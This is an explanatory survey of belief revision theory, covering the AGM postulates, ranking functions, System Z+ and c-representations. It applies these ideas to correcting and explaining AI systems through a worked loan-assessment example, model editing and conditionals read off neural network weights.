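# Belief revision theory as a way to explain and update AI systems: ranking functions, conditionals and conditional probability

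## What belief revision theory is and where it meets AI systems

Belief revision theory is a branch of logic and philosophy that studies how a reasoner should change its beliefs in response to new information, especially information that contradicts what it already believes. It took its present form in the 1980s and also draws on computer science. Several research groups have since proposed it as a basis for AI systems whose beliefs people can inspect and correct.

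*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) opens its survey of the field with an example of the central problem. Suppose a system believes that John is a native of Portugal, that Pedro is a native of Massaguassú, and that the two men are compatriots. It also holds the rule, left tacit in the survey, that compatriots come from the same country. These beliefs imply that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The system then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the four original beliefs is enough to resolve the contradiction. John may come from elsewhere, Pedro may come from elsewhere, the two may not be compatriots, or the rule may have exceptions because people change nationality. Deductive logic shows that the four beliefs and the new information cannot all be true, but it gives no basis for choosing which belief to give up.

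A belief revision theory is meant to supply the missing grounds for the choice, or at least to narrow it. Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, divides such a theory into a formal part, which sets constraints on how beliefs change, and a normative part, which makes a claim about those constraints, such as that a perfectly rational agent never violates them. Most theories in the literature make claims only about perfect rationality. Lin thinks someone will eventually have to explain what a standard for ideal agents implies for real, imperfect ones.

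### Belief sets, belief bases and the three operations

The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who wrote *On the logic of theory change* in 1985. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a *belief set*, which contains all the sentences the reasoner accepts and everything that follows from them. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. No actual reasoner has drawn every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading the belief set as what a reasoner is committed to accepting given its other beliefs, whether or not it has noticed.

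A *belief base* is a finite list of sentences that the reasoner holds explicitly. The reasoner holds other beliefs only because they follow from the base. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", and nobody would want to keep the second sentence after giving up the first. With a belief base, the second sentence disappears automatically once nothing in the base implies it.

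Three operations change a belief set K:

- *Expansion* by p, written K + p, adds p and all that follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction* by p, written K ÷ p, gives up p without adopting its negation.
- *Revision* by p, written K ∗ p, adds p while keeping the whole consistent, which may require giving other sentences up.

The *Levi identity* defines revision in terms of contraction and expansion: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The reasoner first gives up the belief that p is false, if they hold it, and then adds p. The order matters because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. If p were added while the belief set still contained ¬p, the set would then contain every sentence in the language, and no later step could recover the reasoner's earlier beliefs.

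The hard part is the contraction. AGM theory uses *remainders*, the largest subsets of the old beliefs that no longer imply the unwanted sentence. If the four beliefs about John and Pedro form a belief base, there are four remainders, each missing one belief. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the reasoner keeps only the beliefs they share. If the function picks one remainder, the reasoner loses one belief. If dropping "they are compatriots" and dropping the rule tie for best, the function picks two remainders and the reasoner loses both beliefs. If all four remainders tie, the reasoner loses all four beliefs. This construction, *partial meet contraction*, was the 1985 paper's main innovation.

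Gärdenfors proposed choosing between remainders by *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that a law of nature is normally kept over a single observation. But the theory takes this ordering as given. Almeida and Casals count this among the main obstacles to implementing AGM theory, because the theory requires a preference structure but gives little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts.

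### The AGM postulates

The AGM postulates are conditions that any rational belief revision must meet, whatever method is used to choose among old beliefs. Six are basic, and two, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, are supplementary.

| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set. | Commitments extend to consequences. |
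| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The reasoner accepts the new information. | The operation describes what happens once a reasoner has decided to trust an input. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Nothing enters beyond what the old beliefs and p jointly imply. | A new belief needs some support. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p conflicts with nothing, the reasoner just adds it. | Without a conflict, nothing forces a loss. |
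| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | Revision never ends in contradiction unless p is itself contradictory. | An inconsistent belief set contains every sentence and guides nobody. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Rewording the input makes no difference. | Content matters, phrasing does not. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p & q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. | This extends Inclusion to compound inputs. |
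| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p & q) | If q fits with the beliefs held after learning p, learning both together costs nothing extra. | This extends Vacuity to compound inputs. |

A revision operation satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when it is a partial meet revision, meaning that some selection function over remainders generates it. It also satisfies the two supplementary postulates if that function always selects the best remainders according to a transitive ordering.

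Success is the most controversial of the six basic postulates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), because a reasoner may sensibly regard some statements as too implausible to accept on any evidence. A system that satisfies Success believes its latest input even when the input is a lie. Theorists have therefore devised operations without this postulate, such as credibility-limited revision, in which the reasoner accepts an input only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences and otherwise keeps its beliefs unchanged.

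The postulates are also weaker than they look. An operation satisfies all eight even if it responds to any conflict by discarding the whole belief set and keeping only the new sentence and its consequences. If a system built this way were corrected about where Massaguassú lies, it would also lose its belief about who wrote *Hamlet*. Complying with the postulates therefore rules out certain kinds of incoherence in an AI system, but does not guarantee that a correction will leave unrelated beliefs alone. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed further conditions, compatible with AGM, that protect beliefs irrelevant to the input.

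Even Vacuity has an apparent counterexample. Vacuity implies a condition that Lin calls Preservation, which says that a reasoner keeps all its old beliefs when new information is compatible with them. In a case Lin adapts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a woman believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so she suspends judgement on whether they are both Italian or both French, but still believes that Satie is French. Next she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with her current beliefs, so by Preservation she should keep her belief about Satie and conclude that all three are French. Yet it seems reasonable for her to remember her original beliefs, see that all three composers share a nationality, and suspend judgement on Satie's nationality too.

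Defenders of Preservation have ways to explain the case away, and the dispute is unresolved. Lin gives another example that applies to any reasoner that has made mistakes. Someone once dropped a belief for no good reason and adopted its negation. She remembers the mistake and now receives new information that conflicts with none of her beliefs. Applied to her present beliefs alone, Preservation requires her to keep the error, when the sensible course is to repair it. Lin concludes that formal postulates like Preservation fail as conditions on what a reasoner does at a single moment, and that their advocates have to restate them, for instance as conditions on a whole revision strategy or on an agent that has never violated them.

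### Possible worlds, and why a belief set is not enough

In 1988 Adam Grove gave AGM theory a geometrical form. A *possible world* is a complete assignment of true or false to every proposition under consideration. A belief set corresponds to the worlds in which all its sentences are true. These are the worlds the reasoner has not ruled out, so a larger belief set corresponds to fewer worlds.

To revise by A, the reasoner keeps the open worlds in which A is true and discards the rest. If A is false in all the open worlds, the reasoner moves to the most plausible worlds in which A is true. Grove pictured the other worlds as lying in concentric spheres around the open ones, with more plausible worlds nearer the centre, much as David Lewis had done in his account of counterfactual conditionals. The revised beliefs correspond to the worlds in which A is true within the smallest sphere that contains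 any. In contraction, the reasoner gives up A by adding the most plausible worlds in which A is false to the open ones. Grove proved that the revisions defined by spheres are exactly the partial meet revisions that satisfy all eight postulates.

Two people can have the same belief set and still revise it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe holds p and q as separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are p and "Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it". The same beliefs follow from both bases, so their belief sets are identical. If both then learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her to vote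 against it.

In terms of worlds, Abe and Bob start from the same single open region, in which both p and q are true, but they order the worlds outside it differently. For Abe, the most plausible world without party support is one where Ms Smith rebels, while for Bob it is one where she follows her party. The next revision therefore depends on an *epistemic state*, which is a belief set together with the ordering that governs how it will change. For the same reason, a complete list of what an AI system accepts today would not determine what it will accept after a correction.

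Spohn (1988), in *Ordinal conditional functions*, made the ordering explicit. He sorts all possible worlds into numbered layers. E₀ contains the worlds the reasoner does not disbelieve, E₁ the least disbelieved of the others, and so on. When information A arrives, the reasoner finds the lowest-numbered layer that contains a world where A is true (an A-world), and then believes whatever is true in all the A-worlds of that layer. Spohn proved that such a layering is equivalent to a complete scheme of responses, one for each non-contradictory input. The layering therefore determines what the reasoner would believe if it supposed something were true, which is the idea behind the Ramsey test for accepting "if" sentences.

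The rule takes a layering of worlds and returns only an unlayered set of worlds, so the reasoner cannot apply it again when the next piece of information arrives. Spohn considered two natural ways of rebuilding the layers and rejected both, partly because neither allows a reasoner to reverse a change. He instead proposed ranking functions, which assign every world a numerical degree of disbelief.

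### Revision and update

So far the new information and the old beliefs have concerned the same situation, and changing beliefs in that case is called *revision*. Theorists reserve the word *update* for cases where the situation itself has changed. Suppose an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she is told that there is a book there, she should revise her beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If she is told instead that somebody has since put a book on the table, she should update her beliefs and draw no conclusion about the magazine, which may have been there all along. In both cases she adds the same sentence to her beliefs, "there is a book on the table".

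Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon dealt with the difference by giving each sentence a time. "A book at the earlier moment" excludes a magazine at that moment, but "a book at the later moment" does not.

AI developers face both tasks, often under the single name *model editing*, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists both keeping models current as the world changes and fixing individual factual mistakes among its applications. If a model names the wrong head of a company because of an error in its training data, its beliefs about that person's past decisions at the company probably need correcting too. If the company has appointed a successor, those beliefs should stay. An edit request that contains only a question and a new answer does not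 show which case applies.

### From truth maintenance to repeated revision

Computer scientists first came to the subject through practical need. In 1979 Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that record the reasons for each belief and withdraw the belief when its reasons fail. In 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi introduced priorities among the entries of a database, to help decide which to keep when entries conflict. Among philosophers, Levi posed many of the field's questions during the 1970s. Alchourrón and Makinson came to the field from studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors from work on conditional sentences.

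Their joint 1985 paper gave the two traditions a common framework. The framework also included postulates for contraction, one of which, Recovery, remains the most debated condition in the theory. Spohn's paper followed in 1988. Huber's *Ranking Theory* presents Spohn's approach as the solution to the problem of repeated revision that AGM left open. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl approached the same problem differently, proposing four additional postulates that limit how a revision may rearrange the plausibility ordering.

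As the theory developed, it moved away from working programs. In their survey, Almeida and Casals point out that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that computes it efficiently for all large inputs. They add that the early systems ran well enough but had no general account of what made their behaviour rational. They believe that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough for use in real agents, but they leave building such agents to later work.

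### Where an AI system's beliefs might be

All of these operations require beliefs to be expressed as sentences or sets of possible worlds. A trained neural network consists of numerical weights and has no explicit list of beliefs in either form. Researchers have looked for something to treat as its beliefs in three places: a logical description of the trained model, the model's own weights and outputs, and a store outside the model.

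A logical description of a model reproduces what the model does in a form that logic can handle. In 2021, Sylvie Coste-Marquis and Pierre Marquis proposed rectification, an operation that changes a Boolean circuit until it complies with given background knowledge. The circuit is an arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" gates with the same input-output behaviour as a trained classifier. In 2023, Nicolas Schwind, Katsumi Inoue and Marquis proposed operators for editing a Boolean classifier that has mislabelled a case. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (2024) discusses both proposals and uses rules to represent the classifier and its users' feedback. The AGM postulates, or close variants of them, apply naturally to logical descriptions like these.

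Model editing directly adjusts a model's weights, for instance by further training, to change its outputs. Given a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", an editor adjusts the weights until the model completes it with the desired title. Editors hope that related answers will change where they should and otherwise stay the same. Hase and colleagues argue that this makes model editing a case of belief revision, with all of its unsolved problems, and they doubt that language models always have beliefs to edit. A model may express the beliefs of different people depending on the context, or it may passively store data that humans have curated. There is also no obvious reason why training on a few question-and-answer pairs should trigger any belief revision process the model has learned.

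The third approach leaves a language model's weights unchanged and stores beliefs in a separate memory that the model consults. Park's *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (2026) presents one such system, Kumiho, whose design is based on formal belief revision. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) addresses a problem close to Doyle's, which is how to determine which dependent items need revision when a stored item changes. The paper distinguishes this problem from methods that edit a model's parameters.

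A result about one of these places does not carry over to the others. Even if rectification is proved to make a circuit comply with a rule, the network from which the circuit came keeps its old weights and, unless the circuit replaces it, labels cases as before. A memory store may satisfy every postulate while the language model that reads it misses the relevant entry or answers from what it learned in training. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes an AI agent's stored memory from the information that guides its behaviour, and describes failures in which outdated information affects an action without anyone noticing. The doubts that Hase and colleagues raise about beliefs in language models do not apply to a circuit or a database, whose sentences can be read directly. Likewise, a failed edit to a model's weights is not evidence that revising a store would fail.

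## Writing beliefs down as ranks or as probabilities

A system's next revision depends on its whole epistemic state, so a notation for its beliefs has to record the plausibility ordering as well as the accepted sentences. Ranking functions record the ordering in whole numbers. Probabilities are more familiar, and many trained classifiers already output numbers that people read as probabilities. The two notations often agree. Of the two, only ranks give a consistent set of outright beliefs, but adding up many small risks requires probabilities.

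### The loan example

A *ranking function* κ (kappa) assigns each possible world a rank, either a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity, with higher ranks for worlds the reasoner disbelieves more strongly. Rank 0 means the reasoner does not disbelieve the world, and infinite rank means the reasoner considers it impossible. At least one world must have rank 0, because otherwise the reasoner would disbelieve every possible world.

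Suppose a bank uses a system to assess loan applicants. The system represents two propositions about each applicant, d ("has defaulted before") and r ("will repay"). Each can be true or false, so there are four possible worlds.

| Possible world | In plain words | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| ¬d & r | No earlier default, will repay | 0 |
| ¬d & ¬r | No earlier default, will not repay | 1 |
| d & ¬r | Earlier default, will not repay | 2 |
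| d & r | Earlier default, will repay | 3 |

The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true:

κ(A) = min{κ(w) : A is true in w}

An earlier default occurs in the worlds of rank 2 and 3, so κ(d) = 2. Failure to repay occurs in the worlds of rank 1 and 2, so κ(¬r) = 1. Both ¬d and r are true in the world of rank 0, so both have rank 0. The definition implies that the rank of "A or B" is the lower of the ranks of A and B, so "The applicant has defaulted before or will not repay" has rank 1.

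A reasoner believes A when the rank of ¬A is above 0, and the *firmness* of the belief is that rank. The loan system believes ¬d with firmness 2 and r with firmness 1. A rank of 0 for A is not enough for belief in A, as Huber stresses, because ¬A can also have rank 0, in which case the reasoner suspends judgement. A and ¬A cannot both have a rank above 0, since one of them is true in any world of rank 0. Some writers combine the ranks of A and ¬A in a *two-sided rank*, κ(¬A) − κ(A), which is positive for belief, negative for disbelief and zero for suspended judgement. In the example it is 1 for r and −2 for d.

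### Conditional ranks

The *conditional rank* of B given A is the rank of the two together minus the rank of A:

κ(B|A) = κ(A & B) − κ(A)

Subtracting κ(A) removes the surprise of A itself and leaves any further surprise from B. For the loan system, κ(r|d) = 3 − 2 = 1 and κ(¬r|d) = 2 − 2 = 0, so given an earlier default, the system believes with firmness 1 that the applicant will not repay. This conditional belief is consistent with its belief that the actual applicant will repay, because it also believes that the actual applicant has never defaulted.

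The "if … then" of classical logic cannot express this conditional belief. In classical logic, "if d then r" means the same as "¬d or r", which is false only in the world where the applicant has defaulted and will not repay. That world has rank 2, so the system believes the formula with firmness 2, but only because it thinks there was no default. If it supposes there was one, it expects the applicant not to repay. Kern-Isberner and Spohn (2024), in *Inductive Reasoning, Conditionals, and Belief Dynamics*, avoid the problem by giving conditionals three values. A world verifies "if A then B" when A and B are both true in it, and falsifies it when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the conditional does not apply. A reasoner accepts the conditional if κ(A & B) is lower than κ(A & ¬B). By this definition, the loan system accepts "if d then ¬r" and rejects "if d then r".

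According to Huber, a reasoner disbelieves A to grade n if it would take n reports of A, from sources she considers independent and only minimally reliable, to make her give up that disbelief. Two such reports of an earlier default would make the loan system suspend judgement about d, and a single report that the applicant will not repay would do the same for r.

The size of the unit is otherwise arbitrary. Huber notes that ranks have at best a ratio scale, like lengths, which people can give in metres or feet. Ranks of 0, 2, 4 and 6 would describe the same loan system as 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the system would still hold ¬d twice as firmly as r.

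### Translating ranks into probabilities

In *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013) interpret ranks as orders of magnitude of probability. A proposition has rank n if its probability is of the same order as εⁿ, where ε is a very small positive number. They argue that probabilities change so much in everyday reasoning that an order of magnitude is often precise enough. For example, the chance that a new book on someone's desk is about astrology may be less than one in a million, but a zodiac sign on page 1 raises it to nearly 1.

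Taking ε = 0.1 turns the four ranks of the loan example into the weights 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.111, gives probabilities. Repayment occurs in the worlds with weights 1 and 0.001, so P(r) = 1.001/1.111, or about 0.90. Among applicants with an earlier default, P(r|d) = 0.001/0.011, or about 0.09. As with the ranks, repayment is likely in general and unlikely after a default.

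The ranking function does not set ε to 0.1, though. With ε = 0.5 the same ranks give P(r) = 0.60 and P(r|d) = 0.33, and with ε = 0.01 they give 0.99 and 0.01. A bank officer who sees only the ranks can tell which outcome the system predicts, but not how often it would be wrong.

Calculations with ranks closely parallel calculations with probabilities. Taking the minimum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication.

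| | Ranks | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A and its negation | At least one has rank 0 | The two add up to 1 |
| A or B | The lower of the two ranks | The sum of the two, less the probability of both together |
| A and B | The rank of A plus the rank of B given A | The probability of A times the probability of B given A |

The minimum only approximates the sum unless ε is vanishingly small. In the loan example, the two worlds without repayment have a combined weight of 0.11, but the rank of ¬r reflects only the larger weight, 0.1.

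### Outright belief and small risks

Probabilities alone do not settle what a system believes outright. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that believing everything whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.99, can make a system's beliefs inconsistent. If a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Under this rule, the system therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Raising the threshold does not solve this *lottery paradox*, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery.

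With ranks, the conjunction of two beliefs is always a belief. If A and B are both believed, then ¬A and ¬B have ranks above 0, and so does "¬A or ¬B", since its rank is the lower of the two. Huber points out that beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence for any finite threshold on firmness, so a designer can set a stricter standard for belief. If belief required a firmness above 1, the loan system would still believe that the applicant has never defaulted, but would suspend judgement on repayment.

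In the lottery, at least one ticket's victory must have rank 0. A reasoner who treats all the tickets alike must therefore give every victory rank 0 and suspend judgement on each ticket. This avoids the contradiction, but the ranks no longer show that each ticket will very probably lose. The psychologists Go and Anderson (2026) write in *What I Disbelieve* that ranking theory lets a reasoner strongly disbelieve that each ticket will win and still believe that one of them must. The minimum rule excludes that combination, because if every ticket's victory had a rank above 0, "some ticket will win" would also have a rank above 0 and so be disbelieved.

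The rule that keeps beliefs consistent also stops small risks from adding up in the ranks. Suppose the bank has twenty applicants like the one in the example, and their outcomes are independent. The least surprising way for the bank to lose money is for exactly one applicant to default, which has rank 1. The system therefore believes that all twenty will repay, as firmly as it believes that each one will. But under the translation with ε = 0.1, the probability that all twenty repay is only about 0.12. Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge this as a drawback of closing beliefs under conjunction. A bank can therefore use ranks to state and explain what a system believes about an applicant, but it needs probabilities to estimate losses across many loans.

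### Generating ranks from a short list of rules

Writing down a ranking function world by world soon becomes impossible, because n propositions produce 2ⁿ worlds. An application form with thirty yes-or-no questions already allows more than a billion combinations of answers. Most people would also have no opinion about most of them. To take an example from Goldszmidt and Pearl, someone who knows that birds normally fly has probably never considered red birds separately, but should still conclude that red birds normally fly.

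The remedy is to write down a few conditionals and generate the ranks from them. Kern-Isberner and Spohn call this step *inductive reasoning*, in a broad sense. It completes a finite belief base into an epistemic state that determines an answer to any question in the language.

Pearl introduced one method, *System Z*, in 1990. Goldszmidt and Pearl use an extended version, System Z⁺, in which each rule has a strength. A rule "if A then B" with strength δ requires the reasoner to believe B given A with a firmness greater than δ. Many ranking functions may meet all the requirements, and the method selects the one that gives every world the lowest rank the rules allow, where a lower rank means a more normal world.

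Three rules are enough to produce the loan table:

- *Repayment rule*: applicants normally repay (strength 0).
- *Clean-record rule*: applicants normally have no earlier default (strength 1).
- *Defaulter rule*: applicants with an earlier default normally do not repay (strength 0).

The first step is to find the rules that some world can verify without breaking any rule on the list. The world ¬d & r does this for the repayment rule and the clean-record rule. Each of these two rules gets its own strength as its priority, so their priorities are 0 and 1. The defaulter rule does not qualify, because the only world that verifies it, d & ¬r, contains an earlier default and so breaks the clean-record rule. That world also breaks the repayment rule.

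The rank of a world is 0 if it breaks no rule, and otherwise one more than the highest priority among the rules it breaks. The world d & ¬r therefore has rank 1 + 1 = 2. The priority of the defaulter rule is this rank plus the rule's strength, 2 + 0 = 2. The world ¬d & ¬r breaks only the repayment rule, so its rank is 1. The world d & r breaks the clean-record rule and the defaulter rule, so its rank is 3. The table shows these ranks.

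Properties that no rule mentions don't affect a world's rank. If the form also asks whether the applicant has a job, there are eight worlds, but the same three rules determine all their ranks. The system then believes that an employed applicant will repay, just as Goldszmidt and Pearl want a system to conclude that red birds fly.

System Z⁺ handles exceptional cases less well. Suppose we add a rule, with strength 0, that applicants normally have a bank account. The system should presumably conclude that a past defaulter normally has one too, since defaulting on a loan is no reason to think otherwise. But a world's rank depends only on the highest-priority rule it breaks. A defaulter who does not repay already breaks the clean-record rule, so lacking an account as well does not raise the rank. The system therefore draws no conclusion about whether defaulters have bank accounts.

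*C-representations*, which Gabriele Kern-Isberner developed, handle this case better. They assign each rule a penalty, and the rank of a world is the sum of the penalties for the rules it breaks. Penalties of 1 for the repayment rule, 1 for the clean-record rule and 2 for the defaulter rule again produce the loan table. If the bank-account rule has a penalty of 1, a non-repaying defaulter has rank 2 with an account and rank 3 without one, so the system now believes that a defaulter has an account. However, many sets of penalties satisfy the same rules, so a designer needs some further principle to choose between them. For example, raising the penalty of the clean-record rule from 1 to 5 would leave all the rules in force but make the system hold ¬d with firmness 6 instead of 2.

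### The cost of computing ranks

Goldszmidt and Pearl proved that System Z⁺ can find the priorities of n rules with on the order of n² log n satisfiability tests, each of which checks whether a formula is true in at least one world. They had originally conjectured that it would need an exponential search through possible worlds. For 100 rules, n² log n is about 66,000 (with base-2 logarithms), whereas thirty propositions produce over a billion worlds.

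Once the rules have priorities, finding the rank of any formula takes only about log n tests for n rules, or seven for 100 rules. The method sorts the rules by priority and tests whether the formula can be true without breaking any rule in the top half. If it can, the method looks for the highest broken rule in the bottom half; otherwise, it looks in the top half. It repeats the halving until it finds the answer. To answer a question such as "will a defaulter repay?", it compares the ranks of d & r and d & ¬r.

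The result limits the number of tests, but a single test may still be slow, since no known satisfiability algorithm is fast for every formula. The whole computation takes polynomial time if the rules are in *Horn* form, meaning roughly that their conditions, joined by "and", lead to at most one positive conclusion. All three loan rules have this form. Summing penalties can take more computation. Goldszmidt and Pearl cite a proof that a related method, which chooses its penalties by the principle of maximum entropy, is NP-hard even for Horn rules, so no efficient general algorithm for it is known. The proof covers only this way of choosing penalties and does not show that every c-representation is equally hard to compute.

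A program can also check whether a list of rules is coherent, meaning that at least one ranking function satisfies all of them. For n rules, this takes on the order of n² tests. No ranking function satisfies both "applicants normally repay" and "applicants normally do not repay", but one can satisfy a general rule and its exception, such as the repayment rule and the defaulter rule. The result doesn't depend on the rules' strengths, so people can check a list before deciding how firmly the system should hold each rule.

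### Ranks and human readers

To inspect a system's ranks, people need to understand what a degree of disbelief is. Go and Anderson ran six experiments at the University of Waterloo to test whether undergraduates could state such degrees themselves. Participants typed 0 for an outcome that would not surprise them, a higher number for one that would, and infinity for an impossible one.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Task |
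|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168, online | Rank the only language of someone from Quebec, September temperatures in Boston, and a co-worker's taste in music |
| 2 | 63, in a laboratory | The same |
| 3 | 200, online | Rank statements and their negations, including some about house prices and a lottery |
| 4 | 201 of 268, mostly online | Learn where computer opponents hide, then rank the rooms |
| 5 | 209, online | Rank the colours of balls drawn from an urn of partly unknown contents |
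| 6 | 290 of 301, online | Rank the colours and also bet on them |

Participants managed the task and most often rated its difficulty at the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Go and Anderson call the ranks reliable, mainly meaning that the online and laboratory groups gave similar answers. The median rank for a Quebecer who speaks only French was 0 in both groups. For English it was 1 in both, and for Urdu 10 online and 7 in the laboratory. They do not report asking the same people again later, so it is unknown how stable one person's ranks are.

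As the theory requires, participants also generally avoided disbelieving both a statement and its negation. The exception was a lottery in which they held 900 of the 1,000 tickets. Many expressed some disbelief both that they would win and that they would lose. Go and Anderson attribute this to a general distrust of gambling.

The minimum rule for "or" matched people's answers less well. In the first experiment, the median rank was 3 for the co-worker singing along to jazz and 6 for opera, so the rule predicts 3 for "jazz or opera", but the median answer was 5. The medians were 5 for Spanish, 10 for Urdu and 8 for "Spanish or Urdu". Only the temperature question matched the rule. Go and Anderson conclude that people average the two ranks instead of taking the lower one. It is unclear how many participants followed the rule, because the reported shares who gave the minimum, the maximum or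 something in between add up to 104% in the second experiment and 84% in the third.

These answers are not evidence for using probabilities instead of ranks. Anyone who sings along to jazz also sings along to "jazz or opera", so the second statement cannot be more surprising than the first. Probability theory has the same rule, and averaging breaks it whether beliefs are written as ranks or as probabilities.

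Go and Anderson also argue that ranks have advantages over stated probabilities, but their evidence is mixed. In the hide-and-seek experiment, they compared both kinds of answer with the true frequencies. When the opponent used all three rooms equally often, 56% to 58% of participants gave matching ranks, while 31% to 34% gave matching probabilities. But any three equal ranks, such as three zeros, were enough for a match, whereas the probabilities had to be close to one third for every room. Across all opponents, stated probabilities correlated more strongly with the true ones (0.87) than two-sided ranks did (0.77).

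The urn experiments have a similar complication. The urn held 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on red over black but also on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and no single set of probabilities justifies both preferences. In the sixth experiment, 49% of participants showed this pattern in their first bets and only 9% showed it in their ranks. When Go and Anderson combined four rounds of betting, which let participants express indifference by splitting their bets, the figure for bets fell to 1.4%. Much of the improvement with ranks may therefore come from letting people say they have no preference, which ranks do automatically.

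None of the six experiments showed participants ranks that a machine had produced, so any advice about displaying them is an inference. Some participants used numbers from 0 to 10 and others from 0 to 100, so a firmness of 2 may look negligible to one reader and substantial to another. A display could instead compare beliefs, for example by showing that the loan system holds "no earlier default" twice as firmly as "will repay". It should also show whether a rank of 0 means belief or suspended judgement, as the two-sided rank does.

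Readers should not have to combine ranks themselves either. Someone who sees rank 2 for an earlier default and rank 1 for failure to repay may well guess that "one or the other" has a rank between the two, when the system ranks it 1. A program can calculate and display that rank. For questions about many applicants at once, it would also have to show a probability, or a bank officer might take "all twenty will repay" as a forecast.

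## Reading conditional beliefs off a trained network

The designer of a loan system can write rules and generate ranks from them, but a trained network has only numerical weights. In *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) turn these weights into conditionals and prove that the network's behaviour fits them. Their method applies to *multilayer perceptrons*, networks in which each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through an *activation function* to get its output. The method describes the network after training and does not address whether training itself is a kind of revision.

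### From weights to conditionals

The method has four steps:

1. Treat every unit as a concept. The output unit of a picture classifier might stand for "horse".
2. Run the network on a set of inputs and record how strongly each input activates each unit, on a scale from 0 to 1. This activation is the degree to which the input belongs to the concept.
3. For each concept, order the inputs by activation. The inputs with the highest activation are the concept's *typical* instances.
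4. Turn each connection into a weighted conditional. If unit j feeds unit k with weight w, write "typical instances of concept k are instances of concept j" and attach the weight w.

The resulting list is a *weighted conditional knowledge base*. A property counts towards the concept if its weight is positive and against it if its weight is negative. Many units also add a constant, called a bias, to the sum. The method treats the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1.

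The knowledge base gives every input x a score for concept k:

W_k(x) = w_k1 · C₁(x) + … + w_km · C_m(x)

Here C_j(x) is the degree to which x belongs to concept j. Each concept has its own score, which resembles the sum of penalties in a c-representation but adds up weights for the properties an input has instead of penalties for the rules it breaks. Giordano (2021), in *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back*, gives a hand-written example with two birds, Reddy and Opus. Both have wings and feathers, but Reddy is red and flies, while Opus is mostly black and does not fly. Flying has weight +20 for "bird" and −70 for "penguin", so Reddy is the more typical bird and Opus the more typical penguin.

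A conditional can be false even when its weight is positive. In the same example, being yellow has weight +30 for "canary" and being red has weight +20, and nothing is both. The most typical canary is therefore yellow, and "typical canaries are red" is false. Which conditionals a network supports depends on the ordering that all its weights produce together.

### The "approve" unit

Suppose a bank's network has an output unit called "approve", with weight +2 for a steady income, weight −3 for a past default, and no bias. Its activation function is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the weighted sum of the inputs. Each input is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no), so there are four kinds of applicant.

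| Steady income | Past default | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | 0.88 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| Yes | Yes | −1 | 0.27 |
| No | Yes | −3 | 0.05 |

The table lists the applicants from most to least typical of "approve". The first row supports the conditional "typical approved applicants have a steady income and no past default". Comparing only some of the rows gives other conditionals. Of the two rows with a past default, the one with a steady income has the higher activation, so typical approved applicants with a past default have a steady income. Likewise, typical approved applicants without a steady income have no past default.

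The converse conditionals need a separate check. "Applicants with a steady income are normally approved" is about the typical instances of "steady income". Two rows have the value 1 for that input, so they are equally typical, and their activations for "approve" are 0.88 and 0.27. In the logic used in Giordano and Theseider Dupré's experiments, the conditional holds only to the lower degree, 0.27. The unit therefore supports "approved applicants normally have a steady income" much more strongly than "applicants with a steady income are normally approved".

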